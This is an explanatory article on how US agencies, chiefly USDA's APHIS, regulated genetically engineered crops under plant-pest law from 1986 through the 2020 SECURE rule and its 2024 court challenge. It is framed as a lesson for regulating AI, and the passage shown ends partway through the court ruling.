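# Regulating engineered crops as plant pests, and what the case teaches about applying old laws to AI

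## 1984 to 1993: how engineered crops came under plant-pest law

In 1986 the White House chose to regulate genetically engineered crops in the United States under existing statutes rather than a new one. People arguing about how to regulate artificial intelligence now cite the result, which bears on whether agencies should stretch old statutes to cover a new technology or legislators should write a new one.

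The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), a branch of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), has long worked to keep foreign insects and crop diseases out of the country. Since 1987 it has also regulated engineered plants through its power over plant pests, meaning the insects, fungi, bacteria, viruses and similar organisms that injure plants. An engineered soybean is not a pest in this sense, but it came under the law partly because of how laboratories made the first engineered crops.

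### How laboratories engineered the first crops

Genetic engineering, in the sense APHIS used, means changing an organism by recombinant DNA techniques. A laboratory cuts out a stretch of DNA, joins it to DNA from other sources and puts the result into a living cell. For plants, the usual carrier in the 1980s was *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours called crown galls by copying a piece of its own DNA into the plant's chromosomes. Researchers disarmed the bacterium by replacing the tumour genes in that piece with the gene they wanted, then used it to carry the new gene into the plant. The new gene also needed a promoter, a short sequence that switches it on, and the most common one came from the cauliflower mosaic virus, which infects cabbages and their relatives. The finished crop had neither disease, but like most of the early products, it contained bits of DNA from organisms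 that cause plant disease.

### The choice of existing law

By the early 1980s developers wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors, and from 1983 congressional committees held hearings on whether existing law was adequate. Peck (2013), in *Does Regulation Chill Democratic Deliberation?*, reviewed the transcripts and found legislators ambivalent. Geoffrey Karny, an analyst at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, testified in 1983 that apart from the federal pesticide statute no law clearly covered the deliberate release of engineered organisms. John Dingell, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, compared using old statutes to generals fighting a war with the last war's equipment. Yet Dingell had also signed a letter in May 1984, with Albert Gore and two other members, telling the President's science adviser that existing legislation was "probably adequate".

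The main bill was the Biotechnology Science Coordination Act of 1986. Don Fuqua, chairman of the House Committee on Science and Technology, sponsored it, and Senators Dave Durenberger and Max Baucus introduced a companion bill. It would have required a permit from the USDA or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test or release a genetically engineered organism. The bill's section on the EPA defined such an organism as a microbe, cell or tissue deliberately altered to contain genetic material from more than one genus (the grouping just above species). This definition would have applied whether or not any of the DNA came from a plant disease.

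Fuqua told colleagues that the bill gave agencies no powers they lacked, and that its purpose was orderly procedure and public confidence. The bill would also have put a scientific coordinating committee, with open meetings, on a statutory footing. Richard Godown of the Industrial Biotechnology Association objected to the permanence of this: creating a committee by statute was like building a brick wall, hard to take down when nobody needed it any more. The House never voted on the bill. A last attempt, the Omnibus Biotechnology Act of 1990, died in committee. (Whether the agencies' early action took the pressure off Congress is a separate dispute.)

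The Reagan administration had been moving faster. It formed an interagency working group in the spring of 1984 and published a proposal on the last day of that year. The final policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), took effect when it was issued on June 26, 1986. The working group had concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate and offered "more immediate regulatory protection and certainty for the industry" than new legislation could. It saw no single statute that could sensibly replace them, because the products of genetic engineering ranged from vaccines to crops to pesticides, and different agencies already regulated each of those uses. The administration also wanted to avoid impeding what the office called an infant industry.

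Speed seems to have mattered a good deal. Peck reports that Bernadine Healy Bulkley, deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress that the administration wanted something it could operate almost at once, and that the alternatives might take up to two years. That delay would have been short compared with the four decades the arrangement has lasted, but nobody in 1984 could have counted on Congress to finish in two years. The administration did not present the framework as permanent. The office expected it to evolve and acknowledged that legislation might be necessary. A USDA witness also promised that the department would amend its regulations or request more authority if new products required it.

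The framework divided products among agencies by use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated foods, food additives and drugs, mainly under a 1938 statute. The EPA regulated microbes sold as pesticides under pesticide law, and many other engineered microbes under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. That Act covers chemicals, so the EPA had to classify living organisms as "chemical substances". The USDA regulated plants, veterinary vaccines and plant pests. Where two agencies had jurisdiction over a product, the framework usually named one as the lead.

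The legal writer Fogelman objected in 1987 that none of these laws was written with biotechnology in mind, and that each had deficiencies as a result. According to Peck, a microbiologist defending the EPA's interpretation of its statute before a House subcommittee conceded that the agency's definition "grates on the nerves of some scientists", but argued that it had done its best with the law it had.

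### Product, process and the USDA's difficulty

A trigger is the fact about a product that brings it under a regulation. Regulation is product-based when the trigger is what the product is or does, and process-based when the trigger is how it was made. For example, two soybeans might tolerate the same herbicide, one made by gene transfer in a laboratory and the other by a breeder who treated seeds with a mutagen and kept the survivors. Product-based regulation treats them alike, while process-based regulation requires only the laboratory to get permission.

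The White House's stated position was the product-based view. In the framework, the Office of Science and Technology Policy described the new techniques as an extension of traditional ones, and it valued the existing laws because they let agencies treat similar products similarly. The USDA said in the same notice that engineered products would "not differ fundamentally from conventional products". In 1992 the White House made this view formal policy, saying that oversight should be based on risk and "should not turn on the fact" that a developer had used a particular technique. *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Biotechnology Products*, the White House's 2016 restatement of the policy, repeats those words.

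Yet the rule that the USDA proposed on the same day in June 1986 applied to "any organism or product altered or produced through genetic engineering" if it met certain further conditions. The rule did not cover crops that breeders had altered with mutagens, whether or not they met those conditions.

The statute explains most of the mismatch. The USDA had no general power to review new crop varieties for safety, but it could regulate plant pests. On a strictly product-based reading, officials would have had to ask whether the plant itself was a pest. For a soybean, however made, the answer is almost always no, and the review would have ended there. To oversee engineered crops at all, the department needed a fact connecting them with pests, and it found one in the laboratory method used to make them.

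The USDA probably also wanted to reassure the public. Fourteen commenters agreed with its claim that engineered products were not fundamentally different, and six disagreed. The department kept this view but still added new procedures, after acknowledging a need to respond to "public concerns about safety".

The process used to make a product determined only whether the USDA would review it. The USDA promised that the review itself would analyze the product as it would a conventional pest, with attention to its ecological effects. The 1992 doctrine did not change this combination of a process-based trigger and a product-based review, because the doctrine governed only the discretion that each agency's statute left open.

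### The statute and the 1987 rule

The law in force was the Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957. Some later accounts are wrong about this. *A call for congressional action* (2025), a policy brief on the framework's history and reform, lists the Plant Protection Act among the laws the White House applied in 1986, but Congress did not pass it until 2000.

The 1957 definition of a plant pest had two parts. The first was a list of organisms: insects, mites, nematodes, slugs, snails, protozoa and other invertebrates, bacteria, fungi, parasitic plants and viruses, together with anything "similar to or allied with" these, and infectious substances. The second required that the organism be able to injure plants, directly or indirectly, or to cause disease or damage in them or in products made from them. An ordinary crop does not meet the first part, because the only plants on the list are parasites such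 as dodder and mistletoe.

APHIS issued its final rule on June 16, 1987, after receiving 184 comments. The rule became Part 340 of title 7 of the Code of Federal Regulations. APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2025) reprints it, with amendments through 2005, because a court had struck down the 2020 replacement.

The central term is "regulated article". To decide whether an engineered organism is one, a developer looks at the donor that supplied the genetic material, the recipient that received it, and the vector that carried it. The engineered organism is a regulated article if any of the three belongs to a listed group and is itself a plant pest, or if any of the three has not been classified.

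The list, which fills several pages, includes all plant viruses, whole families of nematodes, many orders of fungi and insects, and bacterial genera including *Agrobacterium*. The USDA admitted in 1986 that it was not exhaustive. Many harmless species also belong to listed groups. The test in the proposal, as the 1986 notice summarised it, was only whether an organism belonged to a listed group. The final 1987 definition, reprinted in the National Academies' *Environmental Effects of Transgenic Plants* (2002), allowed for harmless species by also requiring that the organism meet the definition of a plant pest. Under a footnote in Part 340, developers are to use the scientific literature to determine whether an organism meets that definition.

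Another clause lets the head of APHIS regulate an engineered organism with no listed source if he or she determines that it is a plant pest or "has reason to believe" it is one. That judgement still has to be about plant pests, so a worry that a crop might cross with a wild relative and produce a troublesome weed does not obviously qualify.

### How a healthy soybean became a possible pest

Take a soybean to which a laboratory has added a herbicide-tolerance gene from a harmless soil microbe. The recipient is a soybean, which is not on the list, and neither is the microbe. But the laboratory used *Agrobacterium* as the vector, and the promoter came from a plant virus, which makes the virus a donor. Either fact is enough. Synthesising the promoter from scratch would not have helped, since a note to the list extends it to "copies, and/or analogs" of listed organisms' DNA. (The same note can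 be read as requiring that the engineered organism itself be a pest, which would have let the soybean go. In practice APHIS applied the pest test to the source.)

The USDA set out the legal argument behind this in 1986. The 1957 Act covered plant pests and articles that might contain them. The department reasoned that an engineered organism derived from pests "presents a risk of plant pest introduction", because the organism, its culture or its packaging might be contaminated with the pathogen, or the alteration might create a pest new to the country. Officials needed information to rule this out, and a permit application was the way to get it.

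The 1957 Act applied to the movement of pests, but a field trial can take place without anything crossing a state line. The USDA argued that Congress had meant the Act to fill gaps in the protection of American agriculture, and that releasing an engineered pest was "tantamount to" introducing a new one from abroad.

The argument is stronger for freshly treated plant tissue, where live *Agrobacterium* could linger, and for an engineered fungus, which might well be a new pest. It is much weaker for a soybean several seed generations removed from the laboratory. Peck writes that the bacterium or virus "remained" in the engineered plant, but only pieces of its DNA did, and a promoter cannot cause an infection.

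In 1986, the committee that coordinated biotechnology science across government agencies advised that well-characterised regulatory sequences such as promoters, which code for no product, added no risk to microbes when they came from a pathogen. APHIS therefore excluded from Part 340 any non-pest microorganism whose added material consisted only of such sequences, but it made no matching exclusion for plants. As a result, a soybean could come under federal review because it contained viral DNA that officials considered harmless in a bacterium.

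### Permits, and the two routes added in 1993

The rules require authorization to "introduce" a regulated article, which means to import it, move it between states, or release it outside a contained structure such as a laboratory or greenhouse. Under the 1987 system, that authorization had to be a permit. A developer planning a field trial had to apply at least 120 days ahead and describe, among other things, the product's molecular biology, the trial's design and the safeguards against escape. Permit holders must admit inspectors, report any accidental release immediately, and submit results within six months of the trial's end.

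In 1993 APHIS added two lighter routes. The first was notification, in which a developer tells the agency about a planned trial and certifies that the plant and the trial meet set standards. It initially covered six crops, including soybean, and in 1997 APHIS extended it to almost any plant that was not a noxious weed. Under the text that APHIS restored in 2025, the inserted DNA must be stable and of known function, must not cause plant disease, and must not code for anything likely to poison other organisms that feed on the plant. No live vector may remain, and neither the plants nor their offspring may persist after the trial. The agency replies within 30 days. The conditions expressly allow non-coding regulatory sequences from plant viruses, so a viral promoter could make a crop a regulated article without disqualifying it from notification.

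The second addition was the petition for nonregulated status, which became the usual route to market. The developer submits field data and any unfavourable information it knows of, the public has 60 days to comment, and APHIS must answer within 180 days. The developer must show that the plant is unlikely to pose a greater plant-pest risk than its unmodified parent. If APHIS agrees, Part 340 no longer applies to the plant, which allows what APHIS (1995) called "unrestricted introduction". The agency also asks about weediness and effects on other organisms, but the finding it must make is about plant-pest risk.

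### What the 2000 Act changed

The Plant Protection Act of 2000 merged the 1957 Act with the Plant Quarantine Act of 1912 and most of the government's other plant-health laws. It changed little for plant pests. The definition still covers listed kinds of organism that can injure plants, although the list now includes vertebrates as well as invertebrates.

Congress changed the definition of a noxious weed much more. Under the Federal Noxious Weed Act of 1974, a plant qualified only if it was of foreign origin and either new to the United States or not yet widespread there. An engineered version of a common American crop fit neither condition well. The 2000 Act dropped both conditions. A noxious weed is now any plant or plant product that can directly or indirectly injure or damage crops, livestock, poultry or other interests of agriculture, irrigation, navigation, natural resources, public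 health or the environment.

An engineered soybean is a plant, so this power covers it regardless of where its promoter came from. It also covers harms that the plant-pest definition leaves out, such as a crop invading land where nobody wants it. APHIS had acquired a power that suited engineered crops better than the one it was using.

APHIS did not rebuild Part 340 around that tool. Its *Plant Protection Act; Revisions to Authority Citations* (2001) updated the legal citations in dozens of regulations, including Part 340, but left the trigger unchanged. The text the agency restored to the Code in 2025 still has a note referring readers to the Federal Noxious Weed Act, which Congress had replaced twenty-five years earlier.

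## 1993 to 2019: what the plant-pest trigger missed and what it caught needlessly

APHIS kept the 1987 trigger until 2020, while laboratories found new ways to alter plants. Four plants illustrate the effects of regulating a crop according to whether its donor, recipient or vector was a plant pest.

Suppose a company wants a crop that survives a herbicide, so that farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. It could insert a tolerance gene with *Agrobacterium*, or it could take all the DNA it needs from harmless plants and shoot it into cells with a gene gun, which fires metal particles coated with DNA. A conventional breeder might get the same result by finding a plant that tolerates the herbicide through a chance mutation and breeding from it. The remaining plant in the table comes from gene editing, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. Here the laboratory has deleted a few letters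 from one of the crop's own genes and added nothing.

| Plant | Regulated article? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant crop made with *Agrobacterium* | Yes | The vector is a listed plant pest |
| Crop with the same trait, made with a gene gun and no pest DNA | No | Neither the crop nor any source of its DNA is a plant pest |
| Crop with a small gene-edited deletion | Usually not | The finished plant contains no pest DNA |
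| Herbicide-tolerant crop bred conventionally | No | The rule covers only genetic engineering |

The three herbicide-tolerant crops could pose much the same risks. Farmers would spray all of them with the same chemical, which favours weeds that survive it, and pollen from any of them could carry the tolerance to wild relatives. Only the *Agrobacterium* crop needed federal permission, and the reason was unrelated to either risk. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, a review of the American system, draws the same contrasts.

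Gene-edited crops are a less clear-cut case, because laboratories often used *Agrobacterium* to deliver the editing tools and then bred the inserted DNA out. Read literally, the 1987 definition could cover the resulting plant, since a plant pest had served as the vector, but APHIS generally did not regulate such plants once the inserted DNA was gone. Earlier field trials of edited plants could still need authorization. By 2017 the agency had approved more than 350 permits and notifications for organisms made with gene-editing enzymes, many of them involving *Agrobacterium*, according to *Meeting report of the OECD conference on “Genome Editing”*.

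### Kentucky bluegrass

In 2010 the lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro asked APHIS about a real plant much like the gene-gun crop in the table. Scotts had engineered Kentucky bluegrass, a common lawn and pasture grass, to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto sells as Roundup. The tolerance gene came from a small plant called thale cress, and the other added DNA came from rice and corn. Scotts inserted all of it with a gene gun. Developers had once depended on viral promoters, but Ledford explained in *USDA Denies It Can Cut Genetically Modified Grass* that genome sequencing had since revealed similar switches in plants' own DNA.

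In a letter to Secretary of Agriculture Tom Vilsack on September 13, 2010, Scotts asked the department to confirm that the grass was not a regulated article. APHIS agreed on July 1, 2011. The agency reasoned in *Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered for Herbicide Tolerance* (2011) that the grass was not a pest, that none of the organisms supplying its DNA were pests, and that the engineering method had not involved one. It therefore had no reason to believe that the engineered plant was a pest. Peck attributes the result to the gene gun, but the grass would still have been a regulated article if it had contained a viral promoter.

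Scotts could now sell the grass without APHIS's approval and plant it outdoors without a permit. Pollack (2011), in *U.S.D.A. Ruling on Bluegrass Stirs Cries of Lax Regulation*, noted that a different engineered grass had already escaped from the company's test plots and established itself in the wild. APHIS did regulate that grass, a creeping bentgrass also tolerant of glyphosate. In January 2017 the agency released it from Part 340 after finding it unlikely to pose a plant-pest risk (Genetic Literacy Project, *USDA will not regulate Scotts’ and Monsanto’s glyphosate-resistant GMO grass*, 2017), even though its tendency to spread made it a possible weed.

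APHIS could also regulate plants as noxious weeds, a power Congress had broadened in 2000. In July 2002, two advocacy groups, the International Center for Technology Assessment and the Center for Food Safety, had asked it to list glyphosate-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass as a noxious weed. APHIS refused in 2003, a federal court threw out the refusal in 2007, and the agency refused again on the day it answered Scotts. APHIS's *Noxious Weed Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered for Herbicide Tolerance* (2011) described noxious weeds as plants likely to be "aggressively invasive", to have significant negative impacts, and to be extremely difficult to control once established. The agency had assessed engineered and ordinary bluegrass together and concluded that neither was harmful enough to list. Assessing them together probably made a refusal more likely, because ordinary bluegrass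 already grows on lawns across the northern half of the country.

In *A Hole in the Regulation of GMOs that Kudzu Could Fit Through*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Gurian-Sherman (2014) called this an abdication. Bluegrass had scored 24 out of 32 in the agency's weed assessment, and conservationists regarded it as a serious invader of prairies. The agency's standard was so high that even kudzu, a vine notorious for overrunning the American South, was not on the federal list. Gurian-Sherman's stronger point was that APHIS had never written regulations to use the broader definition Congress gave it in 2000. If so, the agency's choices had widened the gap in the law.

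The decision attracted little notice. APHIS sent its letter on the Friday before the July 4 weekend, and when Peck described the case at a meeting of agricultural law professors the following January, nobody there had heard of it. Scotts used the precedent in January 2012, when it told APHIS that it would soon begin field trials of a second bluegrass, which was also shorter, thicker and darker green (Shank 2012, *Enhanced Turfgrass Quality Kentucky Bluegrass*). The company did not ask for a ruling, and the public version of its letter omitted the names of the added genes as confidential business information. It sent a similar letter about tall fescue in 2013.

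### The "Am I Regulated" inquiries

Other developers had asked APHIS similar questions before Scotts did. The practice grew into a routine known as the "Am I Regulated" inquiry, in which a developer described a product and APHIS said whether Part 340 applied. The inquiry was voluntary, so a developer confident that Part 340 did not apply could go to market without asking.

*Lessons for a SECURE Future* (George, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022) counted 170 inquiries in the public files, against 131 petitions for nonregulated status over a period nearly three times as long. APHIS found 165 of the products exempt and five regulated. Other counts are lower. In *Seed World* in December 2019, APHIS reported answering just over 80 letters. A rush of inquiries before APHIS closed the process in June 2020 may explain some of the difference.

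Gene editing was the most common kind of engineering in the inquiries, followed by the insertion of new genes. Small and medium-sized companies sent 86 of the inquiries and universities sent 46, whereas large companies had filed 107 of the petitions. Between 2011 and 2020, herbicide tolerance made up about 43% of the traits in petitions but 7% of those in inquiries. The inquiries more often concerned traits such as growth, and five were about plants that glow.

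When APHIS released the bluegrass decisions, Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists predicted that most engineered organisms would get "a free regulatory pass" (The Hagstrom Report, *UCS concerned with APHIS decisions on GE bluegrass*). She was partly right. Many new products escaped review, but the large seed companies kept filing petitions for their main crops. One reason may be technical. A research manager at Bayer told Ledford that the industry still preferred *Agrobacterium* because gene guns are less predictable and often insert several broken copies of a gene.

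The best-known inquiry concerned a white button mushroom that Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Penn State University, had edited to brown more slowly, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9 to make small deletions. Scientific American's *Gene-Edited CRISPR Mushroom Escapes U.S. Regulation* recounts that Yang presented it to USDA officials in October 2015 and then sent a formal letter. Fungi are on the statute's list of possible plant pests, but button mushrooms do not attack plants. APHIS replied on April 13, 2016, that the mushroom contained no introduced genetic material and that it had no reason to believe the mushroom was a plant pest. This was the first CRISPR-edited crop to go unregulated by the USDA, according to Agri-Pulse's *USDA won't regulate gene edited mushroom* (2016). In March 2018 the Secretary of Agriculture publicly stated the general position that many edited plants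 did not meet the criteria for regulation under Part 340.

The exemptions are not much evidence either way about the products' safety. APHIS was answering a legal question about pests, so it could exempt a slow-browning mushroom and a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass for much the same reason.

### Alfalfa and the harms outside the statute

Even when the trigger brought a crop under review, APHIS could act only on plant-pest risk. This limit came before the courts in a dispute over alfalfa, a major hay crop. Monsanto and Forage Genetics had used *Agrobacterium* to make an alfalfa that tolerates glyphosate, so it was a regulated article. They petitioned APHIS to deregulate it in April 2004, and the agency did so in June 2005. Farmers and environmental groups sued, and in 2007 a federal judge cancelled the deregulation because APHIS had not prepared an environmental impact statement, a detailed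 study that federal law requires before actions with significant environmental effects. The agency finished the study in December 2010, deregulated the alfalfa again the next month, and was sued again almost immediately.

The plaintiffs feared that bees and wind would carry the new gene into conventional alfalfa (bees are the crop's main pollinators). Organic ranchers would then have to pay to test their feed, and those who could not show it was free of engineered alfalfa would lose the organic premium on their meat. Foreign buyers might reject American alfalfa. The plaintiffs also expected farmers to spray far more glyphosate, which would breed resistant weeds and harm wildlife near the fields. APHIS itself forecast that annual glyphosate use on alfalfa would rise from under half a million pounds to more than 24 million.

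The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit accepted that many of these harms might occur but still ruled for the government. Judge Mary Schroeder's opinion for the court in *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack* (2013) held that a plant pest must physically injure, damage or cause disease in plants. Cross-pollination changes the genes of the next generation without injuring a plant in that sense, and APHIS had never treated it as pest damage in any crop. The harm from herbicide use came from the chemical rather than the alfalfa, and regulating herbicides was the EPA's job.

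Following the rule's own logic, the plaintiffs argued that any harm the alfalfa caused was a pest's harm, because the crop contained DNA from *Agrobacterium* and the statute covers anything "allied with" a listed organism. Schroeder called this a stretch, because the disarmed bacterial DNA could no longer injure plants. *Agrobacterium* DNA could therefore bring a crop under regulation without being a sufficient reason to keep it there.

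The court held that once APHIS had found that the alfalfa was not a plant pest, it had no jurisdiction left. The agency could not attach conditions, such as a minimum distance between engineered and conventional fields, and it did not have to consult wildlife officials about endangered species. APHIS had acknowledged in its own study that continued regulation was the environmentally preferred option, but concluded that the law did not allow it. Schroeder wrote that updating the statute to cover such harms was "a job for Congress, not this court".

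The plaintiffs also argued that APHIS should have considered whether the alfalfa was a noxious weed, since resistant weeds would injure agriculture indirectly. The court replied only that a petition under Part 340 did not require the agency to consider this, and noted that nobody had petitioned it to list the crop. It did not decide whether the 2000 definition of a noxious weed could cover such harms. APHIS may therefore have had a way to address some of them, though its high standard for listing weeds made it unlikely to try.

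### The cost of reviewing safe crops

Years before either dispute, the law professor Mandel (2004) argued in *Gaps, Inexperience, Inconsistencies, and Overlaps* that the Coordinated Framework missed risks and wasted money. Mandel counted at least twelve statutes and five agencies or services governing engineered plants and animals. Some risks fell to no agency, others to several agencies with inconsistent rules, and some to officials with little expertise in them. Mandel wanted Congress to close the gaps and agencies to divide the work according to the kinds of risk they understood. Mandel thought this would give better protection at lower cost to companies and taxpayers.

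Developers and many plant scientists were more concerned with the cost. Conko, Kershen and colleagues (2016), in *A risk-based approach to the regulation of genetically engineered organisms*, argued that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and that under existing systems for engineered crops it was not. APHIS repeatedly reviewed familiar changes. In the files that George and colleagues studied, one gene for glyphosate tolerance appeared in 24 engineered plants that went through petitions, and a gene for tolerance of another herbicide, glufosinate, appeared in 31. Yet crops with entirely new changes could escape review, as *The Scientist* noted in 2015. Camacho, Van Deynze and Chi-Ham (2014) of the University of California, Davis, in *Genetically engineered crops that fly under the US regulatory radar*, called the framework "obsolete and an obstacle to the development of new agricultural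 products".

Reviews could run far past the 180 days the rules allowed. In November 2008, APHIS published Syngenta's petition for a corn designed for ethanol production, and it reopened the comment period the next year, received over 13,000 comments and announced its decision in February 2011 (APHIS, 2011). The alfalfa took almost seven years from petition to final release, but the first plant-pest review took only 14 months. Litigation and the environmental study took up most of the rest, and a better trigger would not necessarily have prevented them.

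The most widely quoted cost figure comes from a survey that the consultancy Phillips McDougall published in September 2011 and that BIO (2023), the biotechnology industry's trade association, still cited. It put the average cost of bringing a new engineered trait to market at $136 million, including $35.1 million for regulatory testing and approval. These figures come from large companies developing crops for international sale and include approvals abroad and by other American agencies, so the cost of satisfying APHIS alone must have been lower.

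In a later survey, plant breeders and regulatory experts estimated that a gene-edited crop would take 14 years and $24.5 million to reach market if governments regulated it as genetically engineered, and five years and $10.5 million if they treated it as conventional (Entine, Felipe and colleagues, 2021, *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions*). These are estimates rather than company accounts. The higher total is less than the regulatory share alone in the 2011 survey, so the two surveys' figures clearly measure different things. Both suggest that regulation cost enough to deter a university or a small firm with a minor crop.

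The record of who used each route fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Small developers rarely filed petitions and often sent inquiries, but inquiries also became common just as gene editing made it cheaper to alter plants. Easier access brought in different developers and more products, but George and colleagues found that inquiries introduced new species at almost the same rate per submission as petitions did between 2011 and 2020.

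### What review provided

Defenders of review could point to the field data and public comment that came with each petition. The forecast of a roughly fiftyfold rise in glyphosate use on alfalfa was public because a court had made APHIS study it. The bluegrass had no comparable federal record. The inquiries were also much less open than the petitions. George and colleagues found that 110 inquiries withheld the identity of at least one gene.

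Critics reply that the data mostly confirmed that the crops were safe. The Council for Agricultural Science and Technology (CAST) cites a 2014 review of more than 1,700 papers that found no evidence of new risks or harms from engineered crops. This finding is good evidence against treating every engineered plant as suspect, but weaker evidence that checks were unnecessary, because regulators had generally reviewed the crops that farmers grew on a large scale.

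Defenders also claim that regulation builds public confidence. CAST notes that the governments that wrote the early rules expected them to help the public accept the technology, and Mandel warned that weak regulation would lead to food scares and public overreaction. If acceptance was the aim, the results were disappointing. *The Failure of Federal Biotechnology Regulation* (Peck 2017) cites a survey in which 88% of scientists but only 37% of the American public thought engineered foods safe to eat. APHIS did not review food safety, so the survey does not directly test its work, and nobody knows what the public would have thought with no review at all. Peck blames the old statutes for these doubts, arguing that they left agencies unable to address many public concerns, including damage to the environment and to other farmers' livelihoods.

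## 2004 to 2026: the rewrite, the court ruling and the return to the old rule

In January 2004 APHIS announced that it might widen Part 340 to cover engineered plants that could be noxious weeds as well as those that could be plant pests. The agency took sixteen years to finish a rewrite, and the final version left out the noxious-weed power. A federal court cancelled the new rule in December 2024, partly because of that omission.

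### Two withdrawn proposals

Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who struck down the rewrite, traced its history in *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024). In 2005 the USDA's inspector general, the department's internal auditor, reported that APHIS had not updated its regulations to reflect the broader power over noxious weeds that Congress gave it in 2000. APHIS replied that the coming rule would do so. Meanwhile, engineered genes had turned up in conventional crops in several well-publicised cases. After investigating one case, involving a herbicide-tolerant rice called LibertyLink, APHIS published a list of lessons in 2007, suggesting that developers keep more records, plan for accidental releases and leave minimum distances between trial plots and neighbouring fields. In the 2008 farm bill, Congress directed the agency to act on each issue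 in the list.

APHIS published its first proposal that October. The agency wrote that to evaluate engineered organisms properly, it "needs to exercise its authorities regarding noxious weeds". Under the proposal, it would have considered harm to natural resources, public health and the interests of agriculture. That might have included some of the harms that the alfalfa plaintiffs later argued, unsuccessfully, fell within the plant-pest definition. The proposal received more than 88,000 comments. APHIS withdrew it in March 2015, saying it wanted a fresh discussion of policy. The inspector general reported that year that the agency had still not acted on the noxious-weed recommendation.

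APHIS published its second proposal on January 19, 2017, the day before a new president took office. The agency conceded that reviewing engineered plants for plant-pest risk alone was "not sufficient to properly identify all risks". The old approach had been workable while most engineered plants contained pest DNA and were ordinary crops, which seldom behave as weeds. But developers were increasingly engineering plants that were already weedy, and a plant made without pest DNA could escape review.

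APHIS also explained why its separate noxious-weed regulations, Part 360, could not fill the gap. Part 360 lists weeds by botanical group, so APHIS could list an engineered plant only by listing its ordinary counterpart too. This helps explain why the agency had assessed engineered and ordinary Kentucky bluegrass together.

The 2017 proposal would have lightened regulation in other respects. It would have exempted plants that breeders could have produced by traditional methods or with mutagens. APHIS could still have used Part 330, its general plant-pest regulations, for any exempt plant that posed a potential pest risk. APHIS (2020) described the aim as replacing a policy to "regulate first before analyzing risks" with one that put the analysis first. The proposal drew only 203 comments. In November 2017 APHIS withdrew it in a one-page notice, citing fears that it would hinder innovation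 and create two inconsistent systems.

### How the SECURE rule worked

APHIS published a third proposal in June 2019 and the final rule, called SECURE ("Sustainable, Ecological, Consistent, Uniform, Responsible, Efficient"), on May 18, 2020. The agency had concluded that the old trigger was wrong because using a plant pest to make a plant did not generally make the plant a pest risk, and because newer techniques could produce a risky plant without using a pest.

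For plants, the new rule dropped the test of donor, recipient and vector. It covered any engineered plant unless the plant qualified for an exemption or APHIS had reviewed it and found no need to regulate it. There were three main exemptions.

The first was for plants that conventional breeding could have produced. In the initial version a plant qualified if it had a single change of one of these kinds:

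- a change left behind when the cell repairs a cut in its DNA without a template supplied by the laboratory
- the replacement of one base pair, the smallest unit of DNA, by another
- a gene, or a version of a gene, already known in the plant's gene pool, meaning the plants it can breed with.

The second exemption was for combinations of plant, trait and "mechanism of action", the biochemical process by which the DNA produces the trait, that APHIS had already reviewed. If APHIS had cleared a corn that tolerates a herbicide because it makes a particular enzyme, another company could make a corn that tolerates the herbicide in the same way without a new review. A soybean with the same enzyme would be a new combination, so this exemption would have removed only some of the repeated reviews that George and colleagues counted.

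The third covered plants, including the Scotts bluegrass, that APHIS had already found to be outside Part 340 in answer to an "Am I Regulated" inquiry.

Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt and sell it without telling APHIS, or they could ask the agency for a letter confirming the exemption. For any other plant, a developer could apply for a permit or request a regulatory status review. In the review, APHIS first looked for a plausible way the plant could pose a greater pest risk than its unmodified parent. If it found none, Part 340 did not apply to the plant. If it found one, the agency either did a fuller assessment or kept the plant under permit. Unlike a petition, the review did not require field trial data. The rule also ended the notification route, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell explained in *Final SECURE Rule Will Update and Modernize USDA’s Biotechnology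 Regulations*. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) cites a USDA figure showing that certain reviews under the new process took about 41 days on average.

Of the four plants compared earlier, SECURE would have treated the two engineered for herbicide tolerance the same way, whether the laboratory had used *Agrobacterium* or a gene gun. Both would have been exempt if APHIS had already reviewed that combination, and otherwise both would have needed a review or a permit. The crop with a small gene-edited deletion would normally have been exempt, and the conventionally bred crop remained outside the rule. SECURE closed the gap that Scotts had used, but only for new combinations. The review still concerned plant-pest risk, so a crop that encouraged resistant weeds would probably have passed.

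APHIS had dropped the noxious-weed trigger that both earlier proposals contained. It wrote that the law did not require it to include one and that its existing weed regulations "have functioned well over the years". It promised to keep considering weediness when it assessed pest risk.

### National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack

Farming, food-safety and environmental groups, including the National Family Farm Coalition and the Center for Food Safety, sued in 2021. They argued that the rule had in effect abandoned federal oversight of engineered crops. Two trade associations, one for seed companies and one for biotechnology companies, joined the case on the government's side and argued that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. Donato disagreed, because some of the groups' members were organic or conventional farmers who faced a greater risk of contamination from engineered crops and the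 cost of guarding against it.

The plaintiffs mainly claimed that APHIS had acted arbitrarily under the Plant Protection Act by leaving out its noxious-weed power and creating exemptions without sound science. They also claimed that the agency had ignored the 2008 farm bill, skipped procedures required by the Endangered Species Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, and unconstitutionally given companies government power by letting them judge whether their own plants were exempt.

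Donato rejected the argument that the statute required APHIS to use its power over noxious weeds. Congress had written that the Secretary of Agriculture "may" restrict noxious weeds and "may" issue regulations about them, which left the choice to the agency. But Donato ruled against APHIS because it had not explained its choice. The agency had described shortcomings in its weed regulations for over a decade. In 2020, without addressing any of them, it declared that the regulations worked well. Its lawyers told the court that the inspector general had merely assumed in the reports that using the power would be better. Donato replied that this might have been adequate if APHIS had said it in 2020.

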